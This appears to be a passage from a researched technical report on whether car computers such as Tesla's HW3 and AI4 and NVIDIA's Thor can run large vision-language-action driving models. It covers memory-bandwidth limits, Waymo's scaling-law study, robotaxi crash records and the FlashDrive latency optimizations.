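| HW3 as advertised, 68 GB a second | 74 ms | 1.2 s | 34 m |
| HW3, rival estimate, 48 GB a second | 104 ms | 1.7 s | 48 m |
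| HW3, best estimate, 28 GB a second | 179 ms | 2.9 s | 83 m |

The fault makes HW3 about 2.4 times slower at this task, but HW3 would be too slow even at its advertised bandwidth of 68 gigabytes a second, because the model would take more than a second to write its reasoning. The fault matters more for a model that writes no text and reads its parameters only once per decision. Reading 5 gigabytes would take 74 milliseconds at the advertised bandwidth, which leaves some room in a 100-millisecond interval between decisions. At 28 gigabytes a second it would take 179 milliseconds, nearly twice the interval.

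Slow main memory would have mattered less for the small networks of HW3's early years. Chips of this kind have a small amount of very fast memory next to the arithmetic units, and a network that fits there does not need to fetch its parameters from main memory on every pass. On AI4, according to Patel and Kostovic, this fast memory is about 100 megabytes and stores both parameters and intermediate results. The example model, at 5 gigabytes, is about 50 times that size.

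### Which limit applies: the roofline

A processor can work on one set of parameters while the next set is on its way from memory. The time for each stage is therefore roughly the longer of the two times, rather than their sum:

stage time = the larger of (operations ÷ processing speed) and (bytes read ÷ bandwidth)

Engineers call this the roofline model, after the shape of its graph. Achievable speed rises while memory bandwidth is the limit, then levels off where processing is the limit. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (Waseem and Hassan, 2026) applies the formula to each operation in a model and adds up the results.

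Which limit applies depends on whether the model performs more or fewer operations on each byte than the chip could perform in the time it takes to read one. AI4 can perform 122 trillion operations a second and read 224 billion bytes a second, or about 545 operations per byte. If the model performs fewer than that, the arithmetic units sit idle while data is read from memory.

At four bits per parameter, each byte holds two parameters, and each parameter is used in two operations per token. The model therefore performs four operations on each byte when it writes a single token, which would leave AI4's arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. When it takes in 3,000 tokens together, it performs 12,000 operations on each byte, and processing capacity is the limit, as it is whenever the model takes in more than about 136 tokens together.

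The image tokens are all available at the start, so the model can process them together. It has to generate its reasoning one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. As a result, memory bandwidth usually limits how fast the model produces text, while processing capacity usually limits how fast it encodes images.

Roh and colleagues timed the language part of Alpamayo-R1-10B, which has 36 layers, on the 16-gigabyte graphics card. One layer took 16.6 milliseconds to process the entire input and 0.9 milliseconds to process a single new token. The input in Alpamayo models runs to thousands of tokens, yet processing all of it took only about 18 times as long as processing one token.

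Bandwidth usually limits the component that generates the path too. It processes all the waypoints together, but Alpamayo has only 64 of them, and the component rereads its parameters for each of several rounds of refinement. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) reports that the equivalent component of a robot model called π0 performs 54 operations per byte, and that bandwidth limits it on every processor compared. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) found a similar pattern when profiling π0 on three NVIDIA processors. The language part typically kept more than 90% of the processor active, while the action component kept only 20 to 40% active.

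### Where Alpamayo 1.5 spends its time

*FlashDrive* profiles Alpamayo 1.5 on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics card. The profile covers the model with its original 16-bit parameters, before software shortcuts cut its latency to 151 milliseconds.

| Stage | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the images and taking in the tokens | about 331 ms | 46% |
| Writing about 16 tokens of reasoning | 271.7 ms | 38% |
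| Producing the path | 113.9 ms | 16% |
| Total | 717 ms | 100% |

The time for the first stage is the total minus the times for the other two. Generating the text faster would not by itself bring the total down to 100 milliseconds, because encoding the images and processing the input tokens together take more than 300 milliseconds.

These timings can be used to check the bandwidth formula. If Alpamayo 1.5 is built like its predecessor, it reads about 16.5 gigabytes to generate each token, since this step doesn't use the image encoder or path component. The card's bandwidth is about 1,800 gigabytes a second, so each token should take at least 9 milliseconds. *FlashDrive* reports 56 tokens a second, or nearly 18 milliseconds per token, which is about twice the calculated minimum.

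Much of the gap comes from overhead. A model runs as thousands of small programs on the graphics processor, and the computer's general-purpose processor has to start each one. When the programs are very short, the graphics processor sits idle much of the time. *FlashDrive* reduced this overhead by recording the sequence of programs in advance and merging some of them. Judging by the speed-ups in the paper, these two changes alone brought the time per token down to about 10.5 milliseconds, close to the minimum.

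The overhead of running many small programs can make a small model slower than a large one. Waseem and Hassan timed two models on an H100, a data-centre processor. SmolVLA, a robot model whose language part has half a billion parameters, took 208 milliseconds and ran about 26,000 of these programs per decision. OpenVLA-OFT, whose language part has seven billion parameters, took 42 milliseconds and ran about 2,700. However, SmolVLA plans 50 actions at once, compared with eight for OpenVLA-OFT, so it doesn't need to run as often.

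Latency also depends on the graphics card and on how much text the model generates. Roh and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds for Alpamayo-R1-10B on an older consumer card with ample memory, more than four times the latency reported in *FlashDrive* for a model of about the same size. Generating text took 78.5% of that time, compared with 38% in *FlashDrive*.

The bandwidth formula can also show when a reported timing must come from a smaller model. NVIDIA's paper on Alpamayo-R1 gives 70 milliseconds for generating 40 tokens, or 1.75 milliseconds per token. In that time, a card that reads 1,800 gigabytes a second can read only about 3 gigabytes. At 16 bits per parameter, that is enough for about 1.6 billion parameters, far fewer than there are in the language part of the ten-billion-parameter version. The paper's 99-millisecond cycle was therefore probably measured on a smaller version, unless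 the software compressed the model heavily or produced several tokens per pass.

### Measurements on NVIDIA's Thor

Graphics cards like these draw far more power than most cars could spare for a computer, and their memory is much faster than an onboard computer's. NVIDIA's Thor, sold for cars as DRIVE AGX Thor and for robots as Jetson Thor, is a better guide. The studies below ran robot models on Jetson Thor, so they show how the chip behaves but don't measure the latency of a driving model in a car.

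Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan (2026), in *Characterizing VLA Models*, ran MolmoAct-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, on Jetson Thor and the older Jetson Orin. The paper lists Thor's processing speed as five times Orin's, but its memory bandwidth is only 1.3 times as high, at 273 gigabytes a second against 203. Thor ran the model 1.4 times as fast, which is close to the increase in bandwidth, and most of the extra processing capacity made no difference. Generating tokens took about 75% of the time. Each decision took 20 to 30 seconds on both boards, 200 to 300 times too slow for ten decisions a second.

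*End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) uses the roofline formula to compare Thor with a desktop graphics card, the RTX 5090. The paper gives Thor's processing speed as 250 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the desktop card's as 210 trillion, but the desktop card has more than six times the bandwidth. The calculated minimum time to run the rover's model was 108 milliseconds on the desktop card, limited by processing speed, and 340 milliseconds on Thor, limited by bandwidth. When the researchers ran the model on the desktop card, it took a median of 225 milliseconds, about twice the minimum. They did not run it on Thor.

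On Thor, low bandwidth can also limit the image stages. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* finds that processing limits these stages on most graphics processors, but that bandwidth limits them on Jetson Thor. Waseem and Hassan calculate that bandwidth limits every stage of their seven robot models on Thor. Those models take in between about 150 and 700 tokens, and the number of tokens affects which limit applies. In the *VLA-HWBench* (2026) tests on a Jetson board, bandwidth limited a model that took in 156 tokens, while models with about 600 to 700 were near or past the point where processing becomes the limit.

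Driving models take in more tokens than these robot models because they have more cameras and use several recent images from each. If Thor performs 250 trillion operations a second, processing speed replaces memory bandwidth as the limit on a 16-bit model at about 900 tokens. At the 500 trillion that Vishwanathan and colleagues list, this happens at about 1,800 tokens. A driving model with 3,000 tokens is above both thresholds, so on Thor its image stage is probably limited by processing speed and its text generation by memory bandwidth.

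The same formulas give a rough minimum running time for Alpamayo 1.5 on Thor. At 16-bit precision, the model would need 60 milliseconds to write each token, or nearly a second for 16 tokens. Processing the images would add at least 0.12 to 0.24 seconds, depending on which processing speed is right. The model would fit easily in the 64 gigabytes of memory that NVIDIA lists for the car version of Thor, and Vishwanathan and colleagues list 128 gigabytes for Jetson Thor. But without further changes, it would be far too slow to make ten decisions a second.

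Real software will be slower than these minimums. On the H100, a data-centre processor, Waseem and Hassan measured 9.6 milliseconds per token against a minimum of 3.7, and 5.7 milliseconds after further tuning. The gap may be smaller on chips like Thor. They found that generating text on Thor came closer to the minimum, because reading the parameters takes so long that overhead is a smaller share of the total time. In *VLA-HWBench*, well-tuned software on the Jetson board took 1.6 to 1.8 times the minimum for each step of generating an action. If AI4 behaved similarly, the example model would take about 36 to 40 milliseconds per token instead of 22.

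### Working backwards from the deadline

An engineer who already has the computer can turn the formulas around and calculate the largest model it could run:

largest number of parameters = (bandwidth × time available) ÷ (bytes per parameter × passes)

Suppose the car has to make ten decisions a second and finishes each one before starting the next. In the 100 milliseconds available for each decision, an AI4 chip can read 22.4 gigabytes from memory, while an HW3 chip, which reads 28 gigabytes a second, can read 2.8 gigabytes. A four-bit model that generates 16 tokens per decision could therefore have at most 2.8 billion parameters on AI4 and 350 million on HW3. If the model generated no text and needed only one pass, the HW3 limit would rise to 5.6 billion parameters.

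At ten decisions a second, HW3 can read only about a third of its 8 gigabytes of memory per decision. A model that uses all its parameters for every decision would reach this bandwidth limit long before it filled the memory, so adding memory would not let HW3 run a larger one.

On AI4, processing speed limits model size more than bandwidth does. At 40% of its peak speed, the chip can perform 4.9 trillion operations in 100 milliseconds. A model that takes in 3,000 tokens uses 6,000 operations per parameter, so it could have at most about 800 million parameters. With 500 tokens, the limit would be 4.9 billion. UniAD needs only a few trillion operations per decision, so AI4 could probably handle its arithmetic.

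These limits are generous in giving each stage the full 100 milliseconds and leaving nothing for the car's other software. However, they apply only to models that process every image from scratch. A model that reuses its results from earlier images can be larger, so the calculation does not show how big Tesla's own models are.

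## Whether a larger model drives more safely

In 2025, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, published a detailed study of whether cars with larger driving models would crash less. In simulation, cars drove better as the company used more computation to train their models. But the best models were small compared with language models, and all of them would fit easily in the memory of an existing car.

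### Waymo's scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's performance changes with its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. To find one for driving, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters on data from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers.

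Each model receives a simplified description of the scene: the lines of the road, the state of the traffic lights, and the position, speed and size of nearby road users over the past five seconds. It then predicts how eight road users, including the Waymo car, will move over the next 11 seconds. Training reduces the model's *loss*, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to what the road users actually did.

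The researchers set seven budgets for training computation, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. Within a budget, a larger model gets through fewer training examples, because each example takes more arithmetic. A model that is too large for its budget therefore sees too little data, while one that is too small can't make full use of the data it sees. For each budget, the researchers plotted loss against model size, fitted a curve and took its lowest point as the best size. Across the budgets, the results fit two formulas, in which *C* is the training computation:

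best number of parameters ∝ *C*^0.63

best number of training examples ∝ *C*^0.44

With ten times the training computation, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. Enlarging the model without increasing the training computation will eventually make its predictions worse.

Good predictions don't guarantee good driving, so the researchers also tested the models in closed-loop simulation. They first briefly trained each model further to plan a path for the Waymo car along a set route. Each test drive lasted 30 simulated seconds, with ten decisions a second. The other road users either followed recorded movements or reacted to the car. For every decision, the model generated 128 possible paths, and the software chose one that was close to the others, with some preference for progress along the route.

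A drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled significantly further or significantly less far than the human driver had in the same situation. The number of failures fell as training computation rose, roughly along this curve:

failures = *K* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *K* is the level of failures that remains however much computation is added, and *a* and *b* are positive constants. Every tenfold increase in computation removes the same share of the failures above *K*, so each further improvement of the same size takes more computation than the last. The researchers caution that they tested too narrow a range of compute budgets to establish the curve as a law.

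The result is limited evidence about safety because the failure total can include cases where the car safely waited at a junction but the human driver went ahead, and it doesn't separate these from collisions. A falling total shows that the car drove more like Waymo's safety drivers, which probably means fewer collisions too, but the study does not give a collision rate.

The result also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from size, because the best model for a large budget has more parameters and has trained on more examples than the best one for a small budget.

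### Why the best models were small

For the same training computation, the best driving model had about one-fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model needs a great many examples to cover enough of the less common situations. They also suggest that driving may depend less on stored knowledge than language does, and more on reasoning about space.

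The largest of the 84 models would take up only 0.24 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It generates each prediction in 22 steps, and at each step the processor rereads the part of the model that produces the movements, which holds four-sevenths of the parameters. The processor therefore reads about 3 gigabytes per prediction. By the bandwidth formula, that takes at least 14 milliseconds on an AI4 chip and about 110 milliseconds on an HW3 chip, given its estimated bandwidth of 28 gigabytes a second. The car would also need time to run the networks that identify the road users.

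A small model can also partly make up for its size by generating more predictions. In a separate experiment, the researchers had three models of different sizes each generate between eight and 1,024 possible futures for a scene, then grouped similar futures to leave six. Generating more futures made the predictions more accurate and covered a wider range of manoeuvres. A small model that generated many futures could rival a larger one that used the same amount of arithmetic. Past a crossover point, generating more added little, and the larger model made better use of the computation.

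Sampling may be a better option on a car's computer than this comparison suggests, because the comparison includes only arithmetic, not the time spent reading parameters from memory. A processor can work on many samples each time it reads the parameters. With 16-bit parameters, an AI4 chip could process roughly 500 samples per read before the arithmetic took longer than the read.

Developers can also improve a small model by training it for longer. The formulas give the best model size for a given training budget, but they leave out the computation needed to run the model in the car. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore suggest using smaller models and more training data than the formulas give. The extra data could include Waymo's recordings of how other vehicles move. They estimate that ten miles of observing other road users are about as useful for training as two or three miles of human driving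 in the Waymo car.

These findings have two limits. First, the models receive no camera images. A police officer waving cars through a red light reaches the model as a moving box about the size of a person. A larger model may have learned what the officer's signal means, but it can't use that knowledge if the input omits the signal. The researchers suspect that this limited input partly explains why their results level off.

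Second, the largest model has 118 million parameters, about one-eightieth the size of the ten-billion-parameter example in the previous section. If the formulas held that far, a best-sized model with ten billion parameters would need about 1,500 times as much training computation and about 25 times as many examples as one with 100 million. VLA models avoid part of this training by starting from a language model that has already learned from text and images, so the study does not rule out that they drive better.

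Larger models have not kept improving in every study. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a study by Yao and colleagues (2025) in which the largest models overfitted, meaning they learned details of the training data that did not carry over to new scenes. That study used much less training computation than Waymo's.

### What more visual detail adds

A car can also use more computation for each decision without a larger model, by processing more detail from its cameras. Pei and colleagues tested this while developing SlackDrive. SlackDrive adjusts the amount of image data to the computer's recent processing speed, regardless of what is in the scene, so a child stepping into the road would not by itself make it process more.

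In a separate test, the researchers switched this system off and ran one driving model at three fixed settings on 10,439 recorded scenes. The settings differed only in the number of image tokens, and the model's parameters stayed the same. The collision totals in the table come from adding up the paper's comparisons between pairs of settings, and count only collisions that were the car's fault.

| Image tokens | Time per decision | Operations per decision | Average score (out of 100) | Scenes with a collision |
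|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 54 ms | 4.5 trillion | 62.9 | about 1,560 (15%) |
| 432 | 84 ms | 14.4 trillion | 81.2 | about 500 (5%) |
| All | 226 ms | 56.9 trillion | 88.5 | about 175 (2%) |

Using all the tokens cut collisions to about a ninth of the number at the smallest setting, but most of the benefit came from the first increase. Going from 135 to 432 tokens took 30 milliseconds more and prevented about 1,060 collisions, while using the full set took another 142 milliseconds and prevented about 325 more.

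Individual scenes did not always follow the average. Using all the tokens instead of 432 changed the model's score by less than one point in 53% of scenes, raised it in 28% and lowered it in 19%. In 352 scenes the model collided only when it used 432 tokens, and in 26 it collided only when it used all of them. A video of the model avoiding or causing a crash with more tokens is therefore poor evidence about which setting is safer.

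The scores don't reflect how long each decision took. If an AI4 chip ran this model at 40% of its peak speed, the arithmetic alone would take about 0.09 seconds per decision at the smallest setting, 0.3 at the middle one and 1.2 with all the tokens. At that speed, only the smallest setting could make ten decisions a second, and it was by far the least safe in this test.

Every setting used the same trained model, which was not retrained to work with fewer tokens. The gap between the settings might be narrower for a model trained on 135 tokens from the start.

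### Camera resolution and earlier images

Camera resolution involves a similar trade-off, because distant objects cover very few pixels. In a camera image that is 1,280 pixels wide and covers an angle of 50 degrees, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 100 metres away is about seven pixels across. If the software halves the image's width and height to save time, three or four pixels remain. Doubling the camera's resolution in both directions would make the pedestrian about 14 pixels across, but the computer would have four times as many pixels to process.

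Whether more resolution is worth the delay depends on the hazard. If sharper images let a car at 65 mph detect a stopped lorry 20 metres earlier, they help as long as they add less than about 0.7 seconds of processing. But a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead is already large in the image, so the extra processing only delays braking. A car can limit this problem by using full-size images only where distant detail matters, as Weng and Yun did near traffic lights.

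Earlier images help a model judge how fast a cyclist is moving and in which direction, and keep track of a pedestrian who has just disappeared behind a parked van. If a model takes in four images from each camera instead of one, it has up to four times as many tokens to process, unless it reuses its earlier results. Waymo's study avoided most of this increase by describing each road user with a few numbers. Its models needed 673 tokens for a whole scene with five seconds of history, compared with 3,000 in the previous section's example.

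These calculations show how much computing the extra detail requires and how much time it could save, but not how reliably a model would detect the pedestrian at seven or 14 pixels, which depends on the model, the light and the weather.

### Reasoning in rare situations

The main argument for very large driving models is that they may better handle situations that are rare in the training data. According to the survey by Hu and colleagues, models that go straight from images to actions are unreliable in such situations. They also struggle with ambiguous encounters that unfold in several stages, because they do not reason step by step. A language model has broader knowledge, so it might correctly apply the rule that a police officer's signal overrides a red light, even if few training drives included such a signal.

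This argument is about what smaller models lack and doesn't measure how many crashes reasoning would prevent. It also conflicts with Baniodeh and colleagues' suggestion that driving needs relatively little stored knowledge. Waymo's scaling study can't settle the disagreement, because its models received too little information about a scene to use such knowledge. Average scores are also a poor test because rare situations barely affect them, so a larger model might prevent several of the worst crashes and leave the average almost unchanged.

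Reasoning also takes time. Hu and colleagues describe one response, the dual-system design, in which a language model decides what the car should do and a faster planner produces the path. In DriveVLM, for example, the language model writes out its reasoning or a decision, and a conventional planner turns it into a path. If the two run separately, the planner can keep making ten decisions a second while the language model takes a second or more. But the computer needs enough memory for both, and until the language model finishes, the planner has to respond to events without it.

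Tesla announced in October 2025 that version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driving software, would add reasoning, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Cars with HW3 would get a separate version, V14 Lite. Musk's example of reasoning was a car that drops its passengers at a shop entrance and then finds a parking space. This example illustrates convenience and is little evidence of whether reasoning prevents crashes.

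### What unsupervised driving is waiting for

One view is that unsupervised driving has to wait for larger onboard models, and for computers that can run them, because only a large model has the knowledge to handle difficult situations without a supervising driver. The SlackDrive test gives this view some support, because the same model collided far less often when it could process more detail. 钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘*, a Chinese history of Tesla's driving computers, reports that the company's software team repeatedly complained of having too little computing power.

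Tesla's public statements conflict on whether its cars need a more powerful computer to drive themselves. In October 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla had millions of cars on the road that would become fully self-driving with a software update, according to the transcript in CapEdge's *TSLA* (2025), which implies that the computers in those cars were already good enough. Tesla has since admitted that its HW3 computer is not good enough for full self-driving.

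The other view is that sensors, maps, training data, remote help and validation matter more. Each of the first four can reduce the amount of work the onboard model has to do, or the size of model it needs:

- With lidar, the model doesn't have to infer distances from images.
- A detailed map gives the position of lanes and traffic lights before the cameras can see them.
- More training data can make a small model better without making it slower.
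- A remote operator can supply judgement in a situation the model does not understand, provided that the car can stop safely and wait.

A larger model may be safer, but the company still has to validate it, which means gathering evidence that the system is safe enough to drive without a person.

The disagreement goes back to at least 2013, when Tesla considered working with Google on self-driving. According to 钛媒体, Google wanted to go straight to Level 4, using lidar and detailed maps. Musk thought this was too expensive and preferred to sell a supervised system first, then improve it until it no longer needed supervision. Google's project later became Waymo.

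It can be hard to tell whether a larger model would prevent a real failure. In October 2026 NHTSA (2026) began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. If the allegation is correct, the cars may have failed to read the signs, lacked a map of the zones and their hours, or read the signs correctly and responded badly. A larger model might fix the first or the last of these, but a better map could fix all three more cheaply.

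### What the driverless services show

Waymo has by far the longer record. By September 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*), and they were adding about 50 million miles a quarter (El Español, 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*). In California alone, Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

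Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 such crashes instead of 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8. Waymo also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

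An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The results were apparently less favourable in Austin, which Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out as an exception. In Los Angeles, Waymo's crashes tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor, according to Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026).

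Tesla's service is smaller and newer, and its record is harder to interpret. By the end of September 2026, its robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles with no one supervising in the car (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). On 2 December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but this may include supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). NHTSA put the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles in October. In one week that month, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's, but Waymo was still driving seven times as many nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

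In July, Tesla said its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That distance is too short to show much. At 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, the rate Waymo's figures imply for human drivers, a fleet would average 1.4 injury crashes in 380,000 miles, and about one such fleet in four would have none by chance.

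The Cybercab was in eight crashes during its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two that injured people happened in higher-speed tests with a test driver on board. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) concludes from federal crash reports that robotaxi crashes were rising faster than miles driven and that remote operators had intervened five times. Eight crashes are too few to give a reliable rate.

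Both services show that a car can already drive without anyone on board in some places, using a computer that fits in the car. Driving anywhere, in any conditions, might require a larger one. Waymo's record is long enough to show that its whole system crashes less than human drivers do in the areas where it operates. Tesla's fleet shows that ordinary cars can do at least some of this work. Of the 476 robotaxis it had registered in Texas by 22 September, 409 were Model Ys with steering wheels, according to 钛媒体.

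Neither Waymo's nor Tesla's crash record shows how much the size of the onboard model affected safety. The two companies use different sensors, maps, chips and training data, and they operate in different areas with different arrangements for remote help. If Waymo's cars crash less often than Tesla's, any of these differences could be the reason. Comparing one company's cars over time has a similar problem, because the company also changes its software, service area and fleet.

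A fair test would put two models of different sizes, trained on the same data, in otherwise identical cars on the same roads and compare their crashes. If the smaller model had 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, as Waymo's fleet does, and the larger one had half as many, each group of cars would need to drive tens of millions of miles before the difference could be clearly distinguished from chance. Comparing Tesla's V14 and V14 Lite would not be a fair test, because the cars that run them have different computers and cameras, and supervising drivers prevent some of the crashes that would reveal a difference.

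## Making a large model small and fast enough

A driving model that is too big or too slow for a car's computer may still be usable if engineers change how it runs, store it in less memory, or train a smaller model to imitate it. They usually start with changes that don't affect the model's decisions, and try riskier ones if it is still too slow.

*FlashDrive* combines several of these methods. On a workstation graphics card, they cut the time Alpamayo 1.5 takes per decision from 717 to 151 milliseconds, and the memory it uses from 31.6 to 18.3 gigabytes. The researchers first sped up the software, then tested three shortcuts separately on top of that, combined all three, and finally quantized the model.

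Times in the table are in milliseconds. Path error is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the path the human driver took over the next 6.4 seconds. It is measured for either a single planned path or the closest of six.

| Version | Images and input | Reasoning | Path | Total | Error, one path | Error, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 252 | 272 | 193 | 717 | 1.71 | 0.77 |
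| Faster software | 229 | 171 | 114 | 513 | 1.67 | 0.77 |
| Faster software + reuse of earlier images | 72 | 171 | 114 | 356 | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| Faster software + drafting | 228 | 58 | 115 | 401 | 1.63 | 0.78 |
| Faster software + fewer path steps | 229 | 174 | 48 | 450 | 1.54 | 0.81 |
| All of the above | 71 | 58 | 48 | 176 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| All of the above + quantization | 59 | 45 | 47 | 151 | 1.57 | 0.84 |

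The paper's text gives 114 milliseconds as the starting time for the path stage, but the table shows that this is the time after the software changes. The released model took 193 milliseconds to produce a path. That leaves 252 milliseconds for the images and input, rather than the 331 implied by the text.

### Faster code for the same model

Compiling the model better is the safest method because the computer does essentially the same arithmetic with less waiting. Recording the sequence of the model's small programs in advance and merging some of them saved 204 milliseconds, or 28% of the total time. Image encoding took less than half as long because that stage consists of many short programs. Processing the input tokens got no faster because most of that stage is one long calculation that already kept the processor busy.

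The path error hardly changed. The main drawback is that a recorded sequence only works for inputs of one size. A car that varies how much image data it processes, as in SlackDrive, would need a separate recording for each setting.

### Quantization

Quantization stores each of the model's numbers in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values. Four bits allow 16 values. If a group of parameters lies between −0.8 and 0.7, the values can be 0.1 apart, and a parameter of 0.23 becomes 0.2. But if the group also contains a parameter of 7, the values have to be about 0.5 apart, and 0.23 becomes zero. Engineers reduce this error by giving each small group of parameters its own scale, or by first transforming the parameters so that none is much larger than the rest.

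*FlashDrive* stores each of the language part's parameters in four bits and each of its intermediate results in eight. Four-bit parameters take less time to fetch from memory, which speeds up text generation. Eight-bit intermediate results let the chip use faster arithmetic when it processes the image tokens. *FlashDrive* keeps the path component at 16 bits because rounding errors there directly shift the path.

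Quantization saved only 25 milliseconds, because the other shortcuts had already removed most of the time it could have saved. Its larger benefit was reducing memory use, which let the compressed model generate six candidate paths on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, something the released model could not do. The path error barely changed at this step, rising by one centimetre for a single path and falling slightly for the best of six.

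Rounding parameters to two bits is much riskier. In *Quantizing in the Loop*, Chen, Chamadol and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that control robot arms. One model completed 61.8% of simulated tasks at full precision. At two bits, it completed 55.9% with the best existing method and 40.1% with the worst.

Chen and colleagues trace part of this loss to how engineers choose the rounding. A standard method runs the model on recorded examples and picks the rounded values that change its outputs least. If an input is almost always zero in the recordings, the method can round the parameters attached to it very coarsely without visibly changing those outputs. But a robot running the compressed model moves slightly differently from one running the original, and reaches positions that the recordings don't contain. The input is no longer zero in those positions, so the rounding error affects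 the robot's movements and takes it further off course.

To fix this, they let the compressed model control the simulated robot in 256 runs, add the situations it reaches to the examples, and choose the rounding again. They then adjust a small set of stored values so that the part that produces the movements receives nearly the same information as before. With both steps, the two-bit model completed 60.4% of the tasks. On a real robot arm, a second model succeeded in 58 of 75 attempts with two bits and 59 at full precision. On Jetson Thor, compression reduced that model's memory use from 6.65 to 3.72 gigabytes.

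A driving model could drift in the same way. If rounding makes a car take bends slightly wide, its cameras view the lane from positions that are rare in recordings of human drivers, and the model may make larger errors there. Testing only on recorded drives would not reveal this.

### Shortcuts within each decision

Alpamayo 1.5 processes four recent images from each of four cameras. At each new decision, only one image per camera is new, so about three-quarters of the image processing repeats earlier work. *FlashDrive* keeps the intermediate results for the older images and processes only the newest. This cut the time spent processing images and input from 229 to 72 milliseconds, the largest saving of any single shortcut.

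The stored results are slightly wrong because the model calculated them alongside a different set of images. In a separate test without retraining, the error for a single path rose from 1.72 to 2.04 metres. Retraining the path component on sequences of stored results reduced the error to 1.73 metres, while retraining the language component instead raised it to 4.69 metres. The first decision after a restart also takes longer than the rest, because there are no stored results to use.

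The second shortcut, drafting, speeds up the written reasoning. A small extra model drafts eight tokens at once. The large model checks all eight in a single pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Each pass yielded 5.6 tokens on average, so a 16-token explanation needed about three passes instead of 16. The processor fetches the large model's parameters once per pass, so needing fewer passes cut the reasoning time from 171 to 58 milliseconds. Drafts of 16 tokens were no faster overall because they took longer to write and check.

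Drafting should not change what the model writes, because the large model still accepts or rejects the drafted text. But the speed of generation depends on how predictable the text is. Driving explanations are usually short and formulaic, so they are easy to draft. An unusual scene probably calls for less predictable wording, so the large model would reject more of the draft and take longer. Engineers therefore need to time the reasoning in unusual scenes as well as ordinary ones.

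The third shortcut applies to the path component, which turns random numbers into a path in eight steps. At each step it calculates how the path should change. The early steps settle the general shape, such as which lane to take, and the last ones fit the path to the road. The calculated change is nearly the same from one middle step to the next, so *FlashDrive* reuses an earlier result for four of the eight steps. The path component then took 48 milliseconds instead of 114. Taking only four evenly spaced steps would save about as much time but would skip some of the most important steps.

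### How close the result comes to real-time driving

The compressed model takes 151 milliseconds per decision, or 6.6 decisions a second, which is still short of ten. It runs at that speed on a graphics card that few cars could power or cool. Real driving software often needs several candidate paths to choose from, and the model takes 246 milliseconds to generate six.

On Jetson Thor, a chip much closer to what a car would carry, the same shortcuts reduced the time from 3.8 seconds to 0.94 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 27 metres. With six candidate paths, the model took 1.5 seconds. The released model's 3.8 seconds is about three times the rough minimum from the roofline formulas, so those formulas can show that a model is too slow, but they can't reliably show that it is fast enough.

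Path error fell by 0.13 metres for a single path but rose by 0.08 metres, or 10%, for the best of six. Most of the single-path improvement appeared when the researchers used fewer path steps, and reusing earlier images on its own slightly increased the single-path error. These measurements don't support their suggestion that retraining the model to reuse earlier images made it steadier.

One possible explanation is that the six paths became more alike. A typical path would then be closer to what the driver did, but the set would be less likely to include a very good one. That could matter in an unusual scene, where the right manoeuvre may be one to which the model assigns a low probability.

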